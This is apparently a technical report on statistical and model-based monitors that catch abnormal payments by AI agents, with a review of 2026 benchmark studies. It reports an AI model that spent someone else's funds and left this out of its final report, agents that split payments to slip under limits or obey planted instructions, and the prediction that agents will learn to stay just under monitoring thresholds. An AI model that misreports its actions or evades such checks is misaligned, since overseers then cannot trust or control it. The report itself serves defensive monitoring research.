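Rule-based checks miss abnormal payments that obey every rule. For example, they allow a $5.20 charge for a $4 report, or five $45 payments made in place of a forbidden $225 payment.

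### Outlier scores and the isolation forest

The robust score described earlier considers one quantity at a time. Suppose an agent often buys $4 reports and $40 office supplies. A $40 report then has a common price and a common category, and only the combination is odd. An isolation forest can detect such combinations. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, introduced the method, which measures how easily random cuts separate a payment from the others:

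1. Draw a small random sample of past payments.
2. Choose one quantity at random, such as the amount, and a random cut point between its lowest and highest values in the sample. Put the payments below the cut in one group and the rest in another.
3. Keep cutting each group in the same way until every payment is alone or identical to the others in its group, or until the tree reaches a maximum depth.
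4. Build many such trees from different samples.
5. Count how many cuts, on average, it takes to isolate the payment in question. Unusual payments need fewer.

According to *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021), the inventors suggested 100 trees with 256 data points in each. The average number of cuts, *h*, becomes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 2^(−*h* / *c*(*n*)), where *c*(*n*) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*.

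Here *n* is the sample size, and *c*(*n*) is a typical number of cuts for a sample of that size. A score near 1 means the payment is very easy to isolate.

For trees that use only one quantity, *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) proves an exact formula for the average number of cuts needed to isolate a payment, taken over infinitely many trees. The formula divides the width of each gap between neighbouring payments by the distance from the payment in question to the gap's far end, then adds up the results. If the $130 payment is added to the nine earlier office-supply payments, which run from $22 to $61, the first cut has a 64% chance of falling between $61 and $130 and isolating the $130 payment immediately. On average, that payment needs 1.4 cuts and scores 0.77, while the $40 payment needs 5.1 cuts and scores 0.40. The honest $22 payment scores 0.56 simply because it is the smallest, so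 an alarm at 0.5 would be too sensitive.

This example includes the new payment in the sample. In live use it is faster to build the trees beforehand and run each new payment through them, but the trees then can't separate a larger payment from the largest one in the sample, because no cut can lie above that amount. If the trees are built from only the original nine payments, a payment of $130 or even $13,000 always ends up in the same place as the $61 one and gets the same score, 0.64. An operator can rebuild the trees for every payment, which is slower, or use a simple limit on payment size to catch very large amounts.

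Bad payments can also make one another harder to detect. Thirty $38 payments to the same fraudulent seller form a dense cluster, which looks like normal behaviour. Szalai and Horváth explain that small samples reduce this problem because each tree then contains only a few of the cluster's payments. However, the trees are built randomly, so two forests built from the same history can give the same payment different scores. The exact version of Szalai and Horváth's method always gives the same score, which could help a firm that has to explain why it refused a payment.

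An isolation forest is fast enough to check transactions in real time. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, measured it at under a millisecond per check on an ordinary processor. However, it can detect only isolated points. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that it effectively detects geometrically isolated points, but a $5.20 charge isn't isolated if legitimate prices for the same report range from $3 to $6.

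### Classifiers that learn from labelled payments

An outlier score measures how unusual a payment is, not how likely it is to be bad. A supervised classifier learns to tell bad payments from legitimate ones using past payments that someone has labelled. Yu and Guo describe gradient-boosted trees as the established choice for fraud departments' data, which mixes amounts, categories and counts.

Each tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the payee is new and whether the amount is more than three times the median. The answers lead to a number that raises or lowers the payment's score. Each tree after the first is fitted to correct the errors that remain from the trees before it. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the sum into a probability that the payment is bad.

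Yu and Guo applied this method to agents that read files, send emails and run commands. Their detector has 180 trees, each at most four questions deep, and uses 42 facts about the session so far. Eleven of these describe how the agent's behaviour develops over several steps. They include the share of the last three actions that used a high-risk tool, whether an email recipient is new, and how many steps passed between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside. A payment detector could instead count the steps between reading an unfamiliar web page and paying a new payee. When Yu and Guo removed the eleven facts, the detector stopped 76% of attacks, down from 94%.

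The detector runs before each action and compares a score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the action goes ahead. If it is between the two, the system restricts the agent, for instance by asking for confirmation. If it is above the upper threshold, the system blocks the action. A check takes 4.6 milliseconds on a single processor thread, compared with about 43 milliseconds for alternatives that passed the text through a small language model on a graphics processor.

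Yu and Guo generated all 12,000 of their sessions from templates, so they knew from the start which ones were attacks. An operator monitoring real payments has to wait to find out. A cardholder may dispute a charge weeks later, and OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had spent money from someone else's wallet. Until such a payment is disputed or discovered, the records show it as legitimate.

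Late labels actively mislead the classifier. In training, the penalty for each payment is

penalty = −[*y* ln *q* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *q*)],

where *q* is the predicted probability that the payment is bad, and *y* is 1 if its label says "bad" and 0 if it says "legitimate". Suppose the classifier correctly gives a fraudulent payment a probability of 0.9. With the right label the penalty is 0.11, but if nobody has noticed the fraud yet, it is 2.3. Training then pushes the scores of similar payments down. The newest kinds of fraud suffer most, because there has been the least time to discover them. An operator can leave the last few weeks out of the training data, but then the classifier learns nothing about recent fraud at all.

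This is harder still for ordinary x402 payments, which have no card-style dispute process to produce labels. The labels have to come from the operator's own reviews, which mostly cover payments the system has already flagged. Szalai and Horváth warn that even with plentiful labels, supervised models tend to learn the known patterns of anomaly rather than the boundaries of normal behaviour, and so miss new anomalies. An outlier score is therefore still useful alongside a classifier.

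### Small deviations that add up

Suppose the registry seller's honest prices average $4 with a standard deviation of $0.80. A charge of $5.20 is then 1.5 standard deviations too high, and a cutoff at three standard deviations, or $6.40, will never catch it. One such price means little, but a long run of them would be very unlikely by chance. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, measures how such deviations accumulate:

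*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*).

Here *z*ₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the latest payment exceeds the baseline, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum *S* starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5, each $5.20 charge adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum. The sum reaches 5 with the fifth report and passes the limit with the sixth, which triggers the alarm. If the check runs before the agent's software signs a payment, the firm loses $6 on the first five reports and can stop the sixth.

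The "max(0, …)" keeps the sum from going below zero. Without it, a seller could undercharge for a while to make the sum negative, then overcharge for just as long without an alarm. The test needs one stored number for each quantity it tracks, and updating that number takes a few arithmetic operations.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, advises setting *k* to half the shift that one wants to detect quickly. It also compares CUSUM with a plain cutoff, by the average number of measurements before an alarm:

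| Shift in the average | Cutoff at 3 standard deviations | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones, so it makes sense to run both. The figures are for tests that look for both rises and falls, and a test for rises alone gives about half as many false alarms. The chapter also describes a head start for a process that has just resumed after a stoppage, which would suit an agent returning from suspension. The sum begins at *h*/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while the average run before a false alarm only falls from 465 measurements to 430.

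At one false alarm per 465 payments, an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would trigger about two false alarms a day. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find where a language model starts making things up, and shows how low the false alarm rate must be in a long sequence. A text of about 120 word fragments has about 120 chances of a false alarm, so keeping false alarms to 1% of texts with nothing made up requires a rate near 0.01% per fragment. Likewise, an agent that makes 120 payments a day would need a rate near 0.01% per payment to keep false alarms to 1% of days with no abnormal payments. Raising *h* reduces false alarms, but in the registry example each extra unit of *h* lets through one more overcharged report.

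Other tests for gradual change can raise far more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several of them every day for 30 days on data that hadn't changed. With daily batches of fewer than 200 records, one test, the population stability index, raised an alarm nearly every day. An agent that makes a few dozen payments a day would produce batches that small.

CUSUM's run lengths assume that each payment is independent of the last, but an agent's payments are often related. For example, a single project may need six expensive reports in a row. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether each new value is unusual given the earlier ones. That would help, but the operator would need a model of how each payment normally depends on those before it.

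CUSUM can also miss a lasting price increase if the baseline adjusts to it. Suppose the system moves the $4 baseline a tenth of the way towards the price paid after every purchase, as in the exponential method described earlier. Each $5.20 charge then looks a little less unusual than the one before. The sum rises to about 4.8 at the eleventh report and then falls, so the alarm never goes off. CUSUM should therefore measure deviations from a fixed baseline.

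Freezing the baseline doesn't help if the problem began before the baseline was recorded. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models' performance in long conversations began to decline at the first turn, before any baseline could be recorded. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini also transferred poorly to other models, detecting a deliberate change in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The work isn't about payments, but it suggests that an operator should recheck the settings *k* and *h* after changing an agent's model.

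*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a design for monitoring networks of agents, uses a limit that adjusts itself instead of fixed settings. The limit, *h*, is meant to rise a lot after an alarm and fall slightly after each quiet step, so that the long-run rate of false alarms settles at a chosen level. (The printed formula has the comparison reversed and would raise *h* after every quiet step.) That rate is guaranteed only while nothing is wrong. If a seller overcharges persistently, the true alarms also raise the limit, and the detector gradually becomes less sensitive to the overcharging.

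### Payments among groups of agents

Some schemes can't be seen in any one agent's history. Suppose agent A pays B $100, B pays C $98, and C pays A $96, all within an hour. Each payment could be a normal amount to a familiar payee. Together, the three agents have lost only fees, and each now has a recorded sale that might make it look like an established seller.

A graph method represents each agent as a point and each payment as an arrow. To find money moving in a circle, the system follows the arrows from each agent, keeping to payments that are close in time and similar in amount, and checks whether the money returns to where it started. The number of paths grows quickly with their length. If every agent pays ten others, a single agent has 1,000 three-payment paths and 100,000 five-payment paths. A practical search therefore needs a maximum path length and a time window, and it works better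 as a regular background job than as a check on each payment.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes searching a market's transaction network for circular payments and for price fixing among agents that are supposed to be independent. It also proposes giving every agent a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, which would greatly help the search. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments move between wallets in one linked cluster or back to the same wallet, so circular payments are common. Without a record of which wallets share an owner, it is hard to distinguish a company moving its own money from three sellers faking trade.

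Price fixing shows up in quotes, not in the path of the money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the statistical screens that authorities use to find cartels among human firms. Signs of collusion include unusually similar prices and bidders taking turns to win. For example, if three suppliers' agents used to quote $100, $115 and $130 for the same order and now quote $128, $130 and $132, the standard deviation has fallen from 13% of the average price to 1.5%, while the cheapest offer has risen by 28%. If only some of the suppliers collude, a screen can compare subgroups so that the honest quotes don't hide the pattern.

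This evidence is suggestive at best, because agents built on the same model may well arrive at similar prices independently. A lack of messages between agents doesn't prove innocence either. In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues, cited by Idowu and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In human markets, a suspicious screen result therefore leads to an audit, not an immediate penalty. Agents can also escape in a way that firms can't, because an operator can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost and start again under a new identity.

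### Comparing what the agent says with what it does

A language model can read evidence that other detectors can't use, such as the principal's instructions and the agent's reasoning. In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent bought it. The amount, payee and category of the purchase were all normal, so a detector could tell that it was wrong only by reading the instruction.

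The monitoring model needs the payment data as well as the agent's reasoning. If an agent writes that it will buy one $4 report and then pays $38, the reasoning alone looks fine. Srivastava and Paul make this point about their own test, in which a language model was given only the agents' reasoning and almost never detected actions that contradicted it. A tool for detecting prompt attacks can't replace the monitoring model. Srivastava and Paul tested one such scanner on the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit". The language model scored the sentence 0.95 out of 1, but the scanner didn't flag it because it isn't an attempt to override a model's rules.

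*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads an agent's whole run so far, including the thought, action and result at each step. It labels the run normal or anomalous. If the run is anomalous, the monitor also gives the number of the first bad step, and the system stops the agent, returns it to the point before that step and lets it try again.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues needed many runs with a known error to train the monitor, so they took correct runs, altered one step in each, and had a strong language model continue from there as if nothing had happened. The alterations included false reasoning, wrong tools, needless loops, and carrying on after the task was finished or had become impossible. This produced more than 31,000 faulty runs, each paired with its correct original. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2%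 of cases and the labelled location in 94.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open model, on the pairs.

TrajAD checks the run at fixed intervals and relies on going back to an earlier state, but going back doesn't reverse an x402 payment. To work for payments, it would have to check before every one, whatever the interval.

Advani's Trajectory Guard, a smaller and faster alternative, is a neural network that processes an agent's steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. It is trained to place a task and a suitable plan close together, so a large distance means the plan doesn't fit the task. It is also trained to reconstruct the steps from those numbers, and a poor reconstruction suggests an incoherent sequence. When Advani instead averaged the steps, discarding their order, and gave the result to an isolation forest, the many normal steps diluted the few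 bad ones. Compression has limits too, and the network becomes less precise on sequences of more than ten steps.

The agent's account of its reasoning is also weak evidence in its favour. The OpenAI model that spent someone else's tokens left the spending out of its final report. A monitor that reads the same web pages or messages as the agent may be misled by the same planted instructions, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI judges need protection from manipulation. The reasoning also never reveals a swapped payment address. A language model's objection can therefore justify stopping a payment, but its approval shouldn't override a failed payee check.

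### Setting the threshold

Each of these detectors produces a score, and the operator has to choose the score at which the system acts. A common method is to run the detector on traffic believed to be clean and choose a quantile of the scores. Suppose the operator accepts flagging 1% of legitimate payments. With 1,000 clean payments, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score, so ten are flagged. The operator can set a second, higher threshold above which the system blocks payments outright.

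This method is attractive because it needs no examples of fraud. Advani instead chose the threshold that worked best on a separate validation set in which half of the sequences were faulty. Such a threshold may be far too sensitive for real traffic, where bad payments are rare. A quantile, however, fixes only the number of false alarms and does not show how many bad payments the detector will catch.

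The estimate is also less precise than it looks. With 1,000 clean payments, a 1% threshold depends on just the ten with the highest scores, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Any unnoticed bad payments in the "clean" traffic also push the threshold up, because they tend to score high.

An operator who uses several detectors should apply the quantile to their combined score. When Srivastava and Paul set each of seven detectors to flag 10% of clean traffic, the detectors together flagged 47%. Fully independent detectors would have flagged 52%.

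Ties cause a further problem. Many detectors produce only a few distinct scores, so many payments can share the highest one. If 19 of 1,000 clean payments share it, the operator can block all 19 or none, and no threshold blocks exactly ten. Srivastava and Paul had this problem when they aimed to block 1% of clean sessions. In three separate trials, they blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. A threshold that kept strictly to 1% would have blocked nothing. For the lower threshold, which only sends sessions to review, they preferred to stay under their 10% target. They flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of clean sessions and accepted that they would miss some bad ones.

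### What runs before the money moves

On an irreversible rail, an operator should run as many checks as possible before the agent's software signs. The reported times suggest a natural order:

| Method | Evidence it needs | Time per check | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | request and mandate | about 0.4 ms for a keyword filter | before signing |
| CUSUM | baseline and one stored number | a few arithmetic operations | before signing |
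| Isolation forest | payment history | under 1 ms | before signing |
| Boosted trees | labelled history | 4.6 ms | before signing |
| Small sequence network | task and steps | 32 ms, or 161 ms without a graphics processor | before signing |
| Language model | reasoning, action and mandate | 557 to 892 ms | before signing if in doubt, otherwise after settlement |
| Graph search | many agents' payments | grows with the network | after settlement |

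The last four times in the table come from Advani and from Yu and Guo, who measured them on different machines and on agents' plans and actions, not payments. Even so, the methods differ enough in speed to guide a design. The first four methods together would add less than a hundredth of a second to a payment, while a language model could nearly double the time an x402 payment takes.

The operator can use the fast checks to decide which payments the language model should examine. Payments that break a rule are stopped immediately, payments with low scores go through, and the rest wait for the model. If 5% of payments go to the model and it takes 600 milliseconds to examine each one, it adds an average of 30 milliseconds per payment, but each payment it examines still waits the full 600.

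The language model can also start checking earlier. Yu and Guo suggest running their detector as soon as new material enters the agent's context, and the same could work for a slower monitor. If the firm's agent opens an unfamiliar seller's page, the model can read the page while the agent is still comparing prices, and may have a result by the time the agent is ready to pay.

For other payments, a language model can run its check after settlement, as graph searches do. A warning then comes too late to stop an x402 payment, but it can raise the agent's risk score or remove the seller from the list of approved payees, so that the fast checks stop the next payment. With a card payment, a check that takes several minutes may still finish in time to cancel the order before the seller captures the money.

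## How well do the detectors work when tested?

Four studies from 2026 tested detectors in simulation, on agents' payments or similar actions. The detectors reliably caught some payments that broke a recorded rule, but they almost never caught a genuine seller who overcharged. Detection rates for hijacked agents fell in between. In real traffic, where bad payments are rare, most alarms would probably be false.

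### Broken rules and dishonest sellers

Agentic Commerce Bench is the broadest of the four tests. Srivastava and Paul set their thresholds using only clean sessions, then ran the detectors on 1,821 other clean sessions and on 23 to 46 sessions for each of twenty classes of bad behaviour. They chose a review budget of 10%, meaning that up to a tenth of clean sessions could be flagged for review. The detectors flagged 6.5% of them. Flagging sessions at random at that rate would also catch 6.5% of the bad ones, so only a higher catch rate suggests that a detector can tell bad sessions from clean ones.

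| Share flagged | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| 89% to 100% | claiming a false identity (100%), a seller provoking repeat payments (100%), replaying a payment identifier (96%), exceeding a limit (90%), raising payments step by step (89%) |
| 35% to 72% | planning to evade a limit (72%), acting against stated reasoning (59%), splitting a large sum (53%), a seller adding fees one at a time (43%), obeying a planted instruction (38%), a poisoned tool description (35%) |
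| 11% | paying too often |
| 0% to 6%, no better than chance | substituted payee (6%), charging buyers different prices (6%), routing spending through other services (6%), cheaper tier at full price (4%), overcharging (3%), purchase outside the agent's field (3%), invented fees (0%), rotating payees (0%) |

Both perfect scores come from simple comparisons. The detector for false identities compares the identity an agent claims with the one it authenticated with, and in the benchmark an honest agent's identities always match. The detector for sellers who provoke repeat payments looks for two payments for the same request. It also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice with no adversary involved, so it detects double payment but doesn't identify who caused it. A firm would want both checks, but a score of 100% shows only that the check is in place, not that the detector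 can weigh uncertain evidence. The other three high scores are more informative because those detectors had to learn a threshold from each agent's spending.

The detector caught overcharging in one session in 36, or 3%. Because honest prices also vary, the price check allowed charges of up to 1.45 times the quote. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. This tolerance may not fully explain the low detection rate, since the simulated sellers overcharged by 15% to 70% and some must have exceeded the limit. A high price alone may rarely have pushed the combined score over the threshold.

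The low scores for substituted payees and for purchases outside the agent's field are more surprising, because the fixed rules described earlier should catch both if the operator keeps a trusted record of payment addresses and a written list of permitted purchases.

These percentages are rough. The detectors caught one of the 36 overcharging sessions, but their true detection rate could be as high as about 15%. They flagged 4 of the 37 sessions in which an agent paid too often, and random flagging would do at least that well about one time in five. An average over all twenty classes would mean little, because it would depend on how common each class is in real traffic, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

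*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) found a similar divide in a different simulation. Ogunsusi, a fraud-risk manager at American Express, assigned 1.3 million synthetic card transactions to 1,422 simulated agents with spending limits, permitted uses and trust scores. The simulation included 12,317 attack transactions of five kinds. The detection system, ACAGS, combines boosted trees with checks on the agent's identity and authority.

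ACAGS caught every purchase outside an agent's permitted scope and every misuse of delegated authority, both of which break explicit rules. It also caught more than 99.7% of impersonators and of agents behaving very unusually. But it detected only 72% of attacks in which someone had taken over a legitimate agent and made payments with its valid credentials. It approved 27% of those payments automatically.

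### Why a jailbreak scanner scored zero

Some of the bad behaviour in Agentic Commerce Bench could show up in an agent's reasoning, for example as a plan to evade a limit. Srivastava and Paul tested four tools that read only this reasoning. One was garak, a widely used security scanner from NVIDIA, run with its detectors for a well-known family of jailbreaks (texts that try to make a model ignore its rules). Garak caught nothing in any of the four classes.

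The scanner was working, since it gave the highest possible score to a real jailbreak that Srivastava and Paul supplied as a control. It missed the plan to split a payment in the sentence quoted earlier because such a plan isn't a jailbreak. A language model caught the plan but missed the jailbreak.

The zero for planted instructions should be interpreted with more caution, because Garak read what the agent wrote, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction may describe the resulting transaction as an ordinary purchase. A scanner that reads web pages before the agent does might catch some of these instructions.

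The language model did only slightly better than the scanner overall. It caught 26% of the bad behaviour on average but also flagged 13.3% of legitimate reasoning. Flagging texts at random at that rate would have caught about half as much bad behaviour. A set of text patterns written by Srivastava and Paul caught 20% with no false positives. Because they had also written the legitimate reasoning, they tested the patterns on 80 passages from a model that had not been given the patterns. This test also produced no false positives, but with only 80 passages the true rate could be as high as 3.8%. The whole comparison also rests on few distinct examples, because its 758 texts contain only 51 different wordings.

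### How many alarms are right?

Ogunsusi summarises the fraud detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. For example, the invented detector in the first section has a recall of 70% but a precision of 12%, so its F1 is about 0.2.

Over ten runs, the boosted trees averaged 0.52 using only the details of each transaction. Adding behavioural features, such as how the amount compares with past spending and how long ago the last payment was, raised this to 0.67. Adding the agent's identity, trust score and spending limit raised it only to 0.69. But the behavioural features describe simulated card customers, and some of the useful ones, such as activity at night, may mean much less for agents that work around the clock.

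F1 doesn't measure the share of alarms that are correct, but Ogunsusi's other figures imply that it was about 27% for ACAGS. The system escalated (sent to review or rejected) 1.4% of the 259,335 test transactions, or about 3,631. The test data are a fifth of the full dataset, which contains 7,506 card frauds, so about 1,500 of the test transactions were fraudulent. ACAGS escalated 65.09% of those, or about 977, which gives a precision of 977 / 3,631.

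ACAGS escalated only 1.03% of legitimate transactions, but these made up nearly three-quarters of its alarms because legitimate transactions were so common. It caught a larger share of fraud by value than by number, escalating 83% of the money in fraudulent transactions, because it tended to catch the larger ones.

The 27% may be too low. Ogunsusi reports results for each kind of simulated attack separately, but the overall figures appear to count only the original card frauds as fraudulent and everything else as legitimate. If the test data included a fifth of the simulated attacks on agents, about 2,500 attacks would have been counted as legitimate. Most of the roughly 2,650 "false" alarms could then be correct detections of those attacks.

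Yu and Guo report a much higher precision, 90%, for their detector of attacks on agents that handle files and emails, but half of their test sessions were attacks. If attacks and normal sessions supplied equal numbers of test points, that precision and the detector's recall of 66% imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. If only 1% of real activity were bad, its precision would be about 8%.

For the same reason, their F1 of 0.76 doesn't show that their detector is better than Ogunsusi's, which has a lower F1 but appears to raise far fewer false alarms. F1 scores are comparable only when the tests contain similar shares of bad cases.

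### Following a series of actions

Yu and Guo tested whether a detector does better if it considers how an agent's behaviour develops. Their simulated sessions included four patterns of attack, such as reading a sensitive file and then emailing it to an outsider. Their boosted trees, described earlier, competed with a keyword filter and with two versions of a small language model:

| Detector | Recall | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
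|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, current step only | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Language model, last three steps | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| Boosted trees, whole session so far | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

Recall is lower than the share of attacks stopped because Yu and Guo calculated it at every step, including early steps when an attack still looks harmless. The detector only has to act once before the damage is done to stop an attack.

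Yu and Guo used the language model only to turn text into numbers, which they gave to a simple classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that boosted trees beat a language model that reads a session and reasons about it.

An ablation experiment removed parts of the detector to see which ones matter. The full detector scored an F1 of 0.81 in this experiment. The eleven facts about how behaviour develops scored 0.76 by themselves, and removing them lowered the full detector's score to 0.68. Facts about the tool the agent was about to use scored zero by themselves. Removing the facts about outside content and sensitive files slightly improved the detector, raising the share of attacks it stopped from 94% to 97%. The full detector had stopped 92% in the main comparison, so differences of a few points may be noise.

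### Schemes that involve several agents

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, tested whether checking one request at a time can stop a scheme that several agents carry out together. They built a simulated crypto exchange where ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, traded, sent messages and launched tokens for 72 rounds. Some agents had instructions to manipulate the market. In four of the eight runs, a language model screened every financial request and allowed, flagged or blocked it, though flagged requests still went through. The screening model could see the agent's recent messages but not what other agents had written.

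The model classed 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious and blocked 503 of those, or 17.5%. It blocked 46% of the requests it classed as pump-and-dump, a scheme in which organisers acquire an asset, talk up its price and sell to those who believed them. It blocked 11% of those it classed as coordinated manipulation and 4% of those it classed as wash trading, or trading with oneself to fake activity. Li and colleagues explain that a request to sell can look suspicious by itself, but detecting coordination requires connecting several agents' messages and trades.

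These percentages don't measure recall, because the same model decided whether a request was suspicious and whether to block it, and nobody independently labelled the requests. If the model mistook a manipulative request for an innocent one, that request isn't among the 2,878. Li and colleagues therefore don't calculate precision or recall.

One run shows how a scheme can continue until screening no longer blocks it. An agent launched a token called MOON and held 35 million of them. A second agent publicly predicted that the price would rise threefold to fivefold, and a third bought some. The screening model blocked the creator's attempt to sell in round 3 and four more attempts in rounds 49 to 52. In round 53 it only flagged another attempt, and by the end of that round the creator had no MOON left. The records don't prove that this request emptied the account or that anyone lost money,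 but a system that took the earlier refusals into account would have had good reason to hold it.

Holding every flagged request would have stopped 91% of suspicious requests, but also at least 48% of all requests in the market. Because nobody labelled the requests, there is no way to know how many legitimate trades this would have delayed.

The blocks may still have hurt the manipulators. When the market was rising, the agent assigned to launch tokens gained 5% and 9% in the two runs with screening, compared with 28% and 65% in the two without it. But this could be luck, because there were only two runs of each kind and the ranking of the most successful agents changed almost completely between repeat runs.

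### What a simulated test can establish

Weak tests are common in security research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. These errors include using data that don't represent the real problem and letting a model learn accidental features of the data instead of the attack. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the ten also include testing only in a laboratory and assuming the wrong kind of attacker.

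A test can favor a detector when the same people write both the detector and the attacks. In one of Yu and Guo's four attack patterns, the agent reads a sensitive file and then sends data out, and one of their detector's features counts the steps between those two actions. Other features look for steadily riskier tools and for bursts of risky actions, which match two more of the patterns, so it is unsurprising that these features mattered most in the ablation. Yu and Guo also spread the signs of each attack over several steps, and they acknowledge that this is why detectors that read only one step did so badly.

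Srivastava and Paul also wrote both sides of their test, but they took more precautions. They checked that a classifier couldn't recognise any class from irrelevant features such as session length. They also weakened their own detectors in stages and confirmed that the benchmark ranked the versions in the right order. These checks make the low scores more credible, but they can't show that real sellers cheat in the same ways as the simulated ones. Their company would benefit if customers thought existing security tools were inadequate, but most of the failures they report are of their own detectors.

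Ogunsusi's first comparison of classifiers used a random split between training and test data, so the models trained on transactions that happened after some of those in the test. Arp and colleagues warn that this makes results look too good, since a deployed detector can't train on future transactions.

Real data wouldn't automatically fix these problems. Ling and colleagues could show that about 54% of the value of x402 payments on Base came from manufactured activity rather than independent purchases. They could trace only about $188,000 to a service they could name. Detectors trained on a benchmark built from all of that traffic would partly learn to treat fake commerce as normal.

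Visa's researchers used a stronger design for card payments. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAgent*, gave four of the company's fraud detectors extra information about the recent behaviour of cards and merchants. They first tested the change on past transactions, then on live traffic, recording every score before anyone knew whether the transaction was bad. The improvement in Visa's main business measure was smaller on live traffic for three of the four detectors:

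| Detector | Gain on past transactions | Gain on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 10.9% |

Some of the decline may have come from ageing information, because Fang and colleagues deliberately didn't update it between the tests. Visa keeps the absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much fraud the detectors catch. But an operator of agents could run the same kind of test by using a detector in the trial mode described earlier, which scores payments without blocking them, and comparing the scores with what people later find out about those payments.

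None of the four studies of agents tested a detector against an adversary that adapts to it. Srivastava and Paul call this the harder and more realistic case. They built a tool to simulate it but chose not to release it, and their published attacks do not change in response to the detector. The 89% score on attacks that raise payments step by step is probably optimistic, because an adversary that noticed the refusals could change its approach.

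### Should thresholds be secret?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues predict that advanced agents will learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing their payments to avoid triggering a halt. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. An agent might do this without intending fraud, because refusals get in the way of its task.

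Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to be hidden and to change over time, much as an auditor doesn't announce which records they will examine. They would also withhold details of the monitoring system from the agents. In principle, an agent that doesn't know where the limit is has to stay well below it to be safe. They haven't tested the idea.

Secrecy can also hurt honest users. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied lenders that expect applicants to adjust their finances to get a loan. Such a lender sets a higher bar to keep out unqualified applicants who do this, so some qualified applicants must also adjust to clear it. If the rule is secret, they have to guess how from other people's results. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as

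price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a public rule.

In experiments with data from the lending site Prosper, keeping the decision rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen thousands. Among qualified applicants who had little information and whom a public rule would have accepted, the secret rule wrongly rejected roughly half. In some of the experiments, secrecy reduced errors.

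Changing the rule could add to the problem. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analysed what happens when people can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. A number *γ* between 0 and 1 measures how slowly they forget old rules. The paper proves that the decision-maker can make about 1/(1 − *γ*) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, or ten times as many if *γ* is 0.9. This worst-case result covers only rules that don't involve chance.

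How far these findings apply to payments depends on whether honest agents have to change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. If a system expects agents to register a new seller before paying it but doesn't say so, honest agents will trigger alarms they could easily have avoided. Keeping the exact threshold secret does little harm to honest users if ordinary purchases pass anyway.

Detection rules may also not stay secret. Ghalme and colleagues point out that people can learn about a hidden rule from its decisions, and describe volunteers in Germany who pooled their data to work out a secret credit-scoring formula. An agent that makes thousands of payments a day sees far more decisions than a loan applicant does.

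A reasonable compromise would be to publish the spending limits and the steps honest agents need to follow, but keep the exact risk-score thresholds private. An operator could also pick some payments at random for closer inspection. Everyone could know about these checks without being able to predict which payments they would cover.

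## What can be done automatically once a transaction is flagged?

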